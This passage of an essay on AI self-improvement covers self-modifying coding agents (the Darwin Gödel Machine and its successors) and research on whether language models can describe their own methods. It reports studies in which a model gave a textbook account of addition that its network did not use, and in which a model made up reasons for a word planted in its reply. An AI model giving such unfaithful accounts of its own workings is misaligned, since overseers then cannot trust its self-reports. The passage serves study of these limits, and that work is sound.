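After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, up from 20.0% at the start. In a separate run on Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools, such as one that could replace a few words in a file, where the original could only replace the whole file. They had also begun to make several attempts at a problem and have a model pick the best.

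An agent can improve without describing its skill, for example by choosing among several attempts. This works because models can often judge a solution better than they can produce one. The agent's new code had the model write several programs and judge them, but it did not represent how the model does either.

EURISKO lacked most of the conditions that made this possible. It had no expert programmer's knowledge, whereas Claude had learned a great deal about programming from examples, without anyone having to state it. The Darwin Gödel Machine could also test each new agent on its intended work, and a faulty version did no lasting damage because the earlier ones were still in the archive. In a comparison without the archive, where each agent could only modify the latest working version, one bad change made further progress harder. The best agent's ancestors included two that scored worse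 than their parents, so a program that kept only improvements would not have reached it.

Another comparison tested whether it mattered that the agents improved themselves. The original agent made all the changes, while its descendants only solved the tasks. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off. This suggests that agents that were better at the tasks were also better at making improvements. However, a run took about two weeks and was expensive, so the comparison rests on few repetitions.

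The new code also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet in place of the earlier version, the original agent solved 19.0% of the problems and the rewritten agent solved 59.5%. The newer model did not improve the original agent's score, but it raised the rewritten agent's score, which had been 50.0% with the older model. An agent's performance therefore depends on how its weights and text interact, and improving only one of them may have little effect.

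The agents could not change the archive, the method of choosing parents or the tests. *Hyperagents* (2026), a successor, removes part of this restriction. The original design assumes that an agent that gets better at programming also gets better at modifying itself, which may not hold when the task is not programming. In the new design, the part that performs tasks and the part that proposes changes belong to one program, and the agent can rewrite both.

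*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two other successors. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by how well its whole line of descendants performs, since an agent with a mediocre score may still be a good starting point. Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools during a task instead of between rounds of testing.

The narrower version of premise 2 holds in all these systems, because the agents directly changed only what they could represent, which was code and instructions. Zhang et al. and Tao et al. both note that the frozen model limits how far such improvement can go. To get past this limit, an agent would have to train its successor's weights or find some way to describe what is in them.

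### Can a model describe its own methods?

A language model can at least be asked how it does something. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper by Anthropic's interpretability researchers, compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59 with the computation it used. To trace that computation, the researchers replaced parts of the network with an approximation that was easier to interpret because each component responded to something recognizable. They followed how these components influenced one another, then altered some of them to check that the model's answer changed as expected.

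The model used two paths at once. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out its last digit exactly from the final digits of the two numbers, 6 and 9. Together these determine the answer, because the only number between 88 and 97 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply was that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. This method is correct, but the network had not used it. Training had taught the model to produce right answers and, separately, how people explain addition, without requiring the two to match.

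The result resembles Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's claim that experts, when asked for their rules, recite those they learned as beginners. But the experts had once used those rules, while there is no sign that the model ever added by carrying before it learned its own method. Polanyi's cyclists, who may have quite wrong ideas about how they balance, are perhaps a closer comparison.

An agent that tried to improve its mental arithmetic from this explanation would look for faults in the wrong place. If its answers were sometimes out by 10, it might tell itself to remember the carried digit, when the fault was in its estimate of the answer's size. The instruction could still help if the agent wrote out each step of the school method, because later steps would depend on the earlier written ones and the agent would then be using the method it describes. The written procedure would replace the unstated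 skill without improving it.

Models can sometimes describe their own behaviour correctly, even when their training did not name it. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of a behaviour that the examples did not name. They trained one model to choose risky options over safe ones, using text that never mentioned risk. When they later asked it to describe its attitude, it used words such as "bold". Models trained to write insecure code likewise reported that their code was insecure. Training that changes a model's behaviour can therefore also change what the model says about that behaviour, without anybody intending it.

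These descriptions covered what the models tended to do, while the question about addition was about how the model added. A person can similarly know that she is a cautious driver without being able to say how she judges a gap in traffic. Knowing a tendency is often sufficient for self-improvement. An agent that correctly reports that it takes too many risks could add a warning to its own instructions without knowing which weights cause the behavior.

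Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested more directly whether a model's reports depend on what is happening inside it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), he recorded the pattern of internal activity for a particular idea, such as text in capital letters. He then added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated task and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The most successful models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and named the idea about 20% of the time with the best settings. They sometimes did so before the idea had affected anything they had written, so in those cases they could not have inferred it from their own words.

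In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word into a model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident. If he had also inserted the matching idea into the model's earlier internal activity, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended partly on a record of its earlier internal state, and that record could be false.

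The experiments show that some reports have the right kind of cause, but a success rate of about one in five is too low for an agent to rely on. The experiments also concern the content of the model's activity, such as which idea is present, so a model that can report thinking about capital letters may be no better at explaining how it adds.

Researchers can also try to describe a network's activity from outside, much as Biederman and Shiffrar put into words what the chicken sexer saw. The addition study did this for one kind of sum, but Anthropic's researchers reported that its method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

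Such a description could give an agent terms for parts of its competence that its instructions do not mention, much as recordings of faulty cars gave the garage program a term for clicks. Whoever uses the description would have to check that it matches the activity, since a fluent description can be as wrong as the model's account of carrying the 1. The addition study could check this by changing the activity and observing the answer. For a skill file, the check is to revise the file according to the description and see whether the agent does better.
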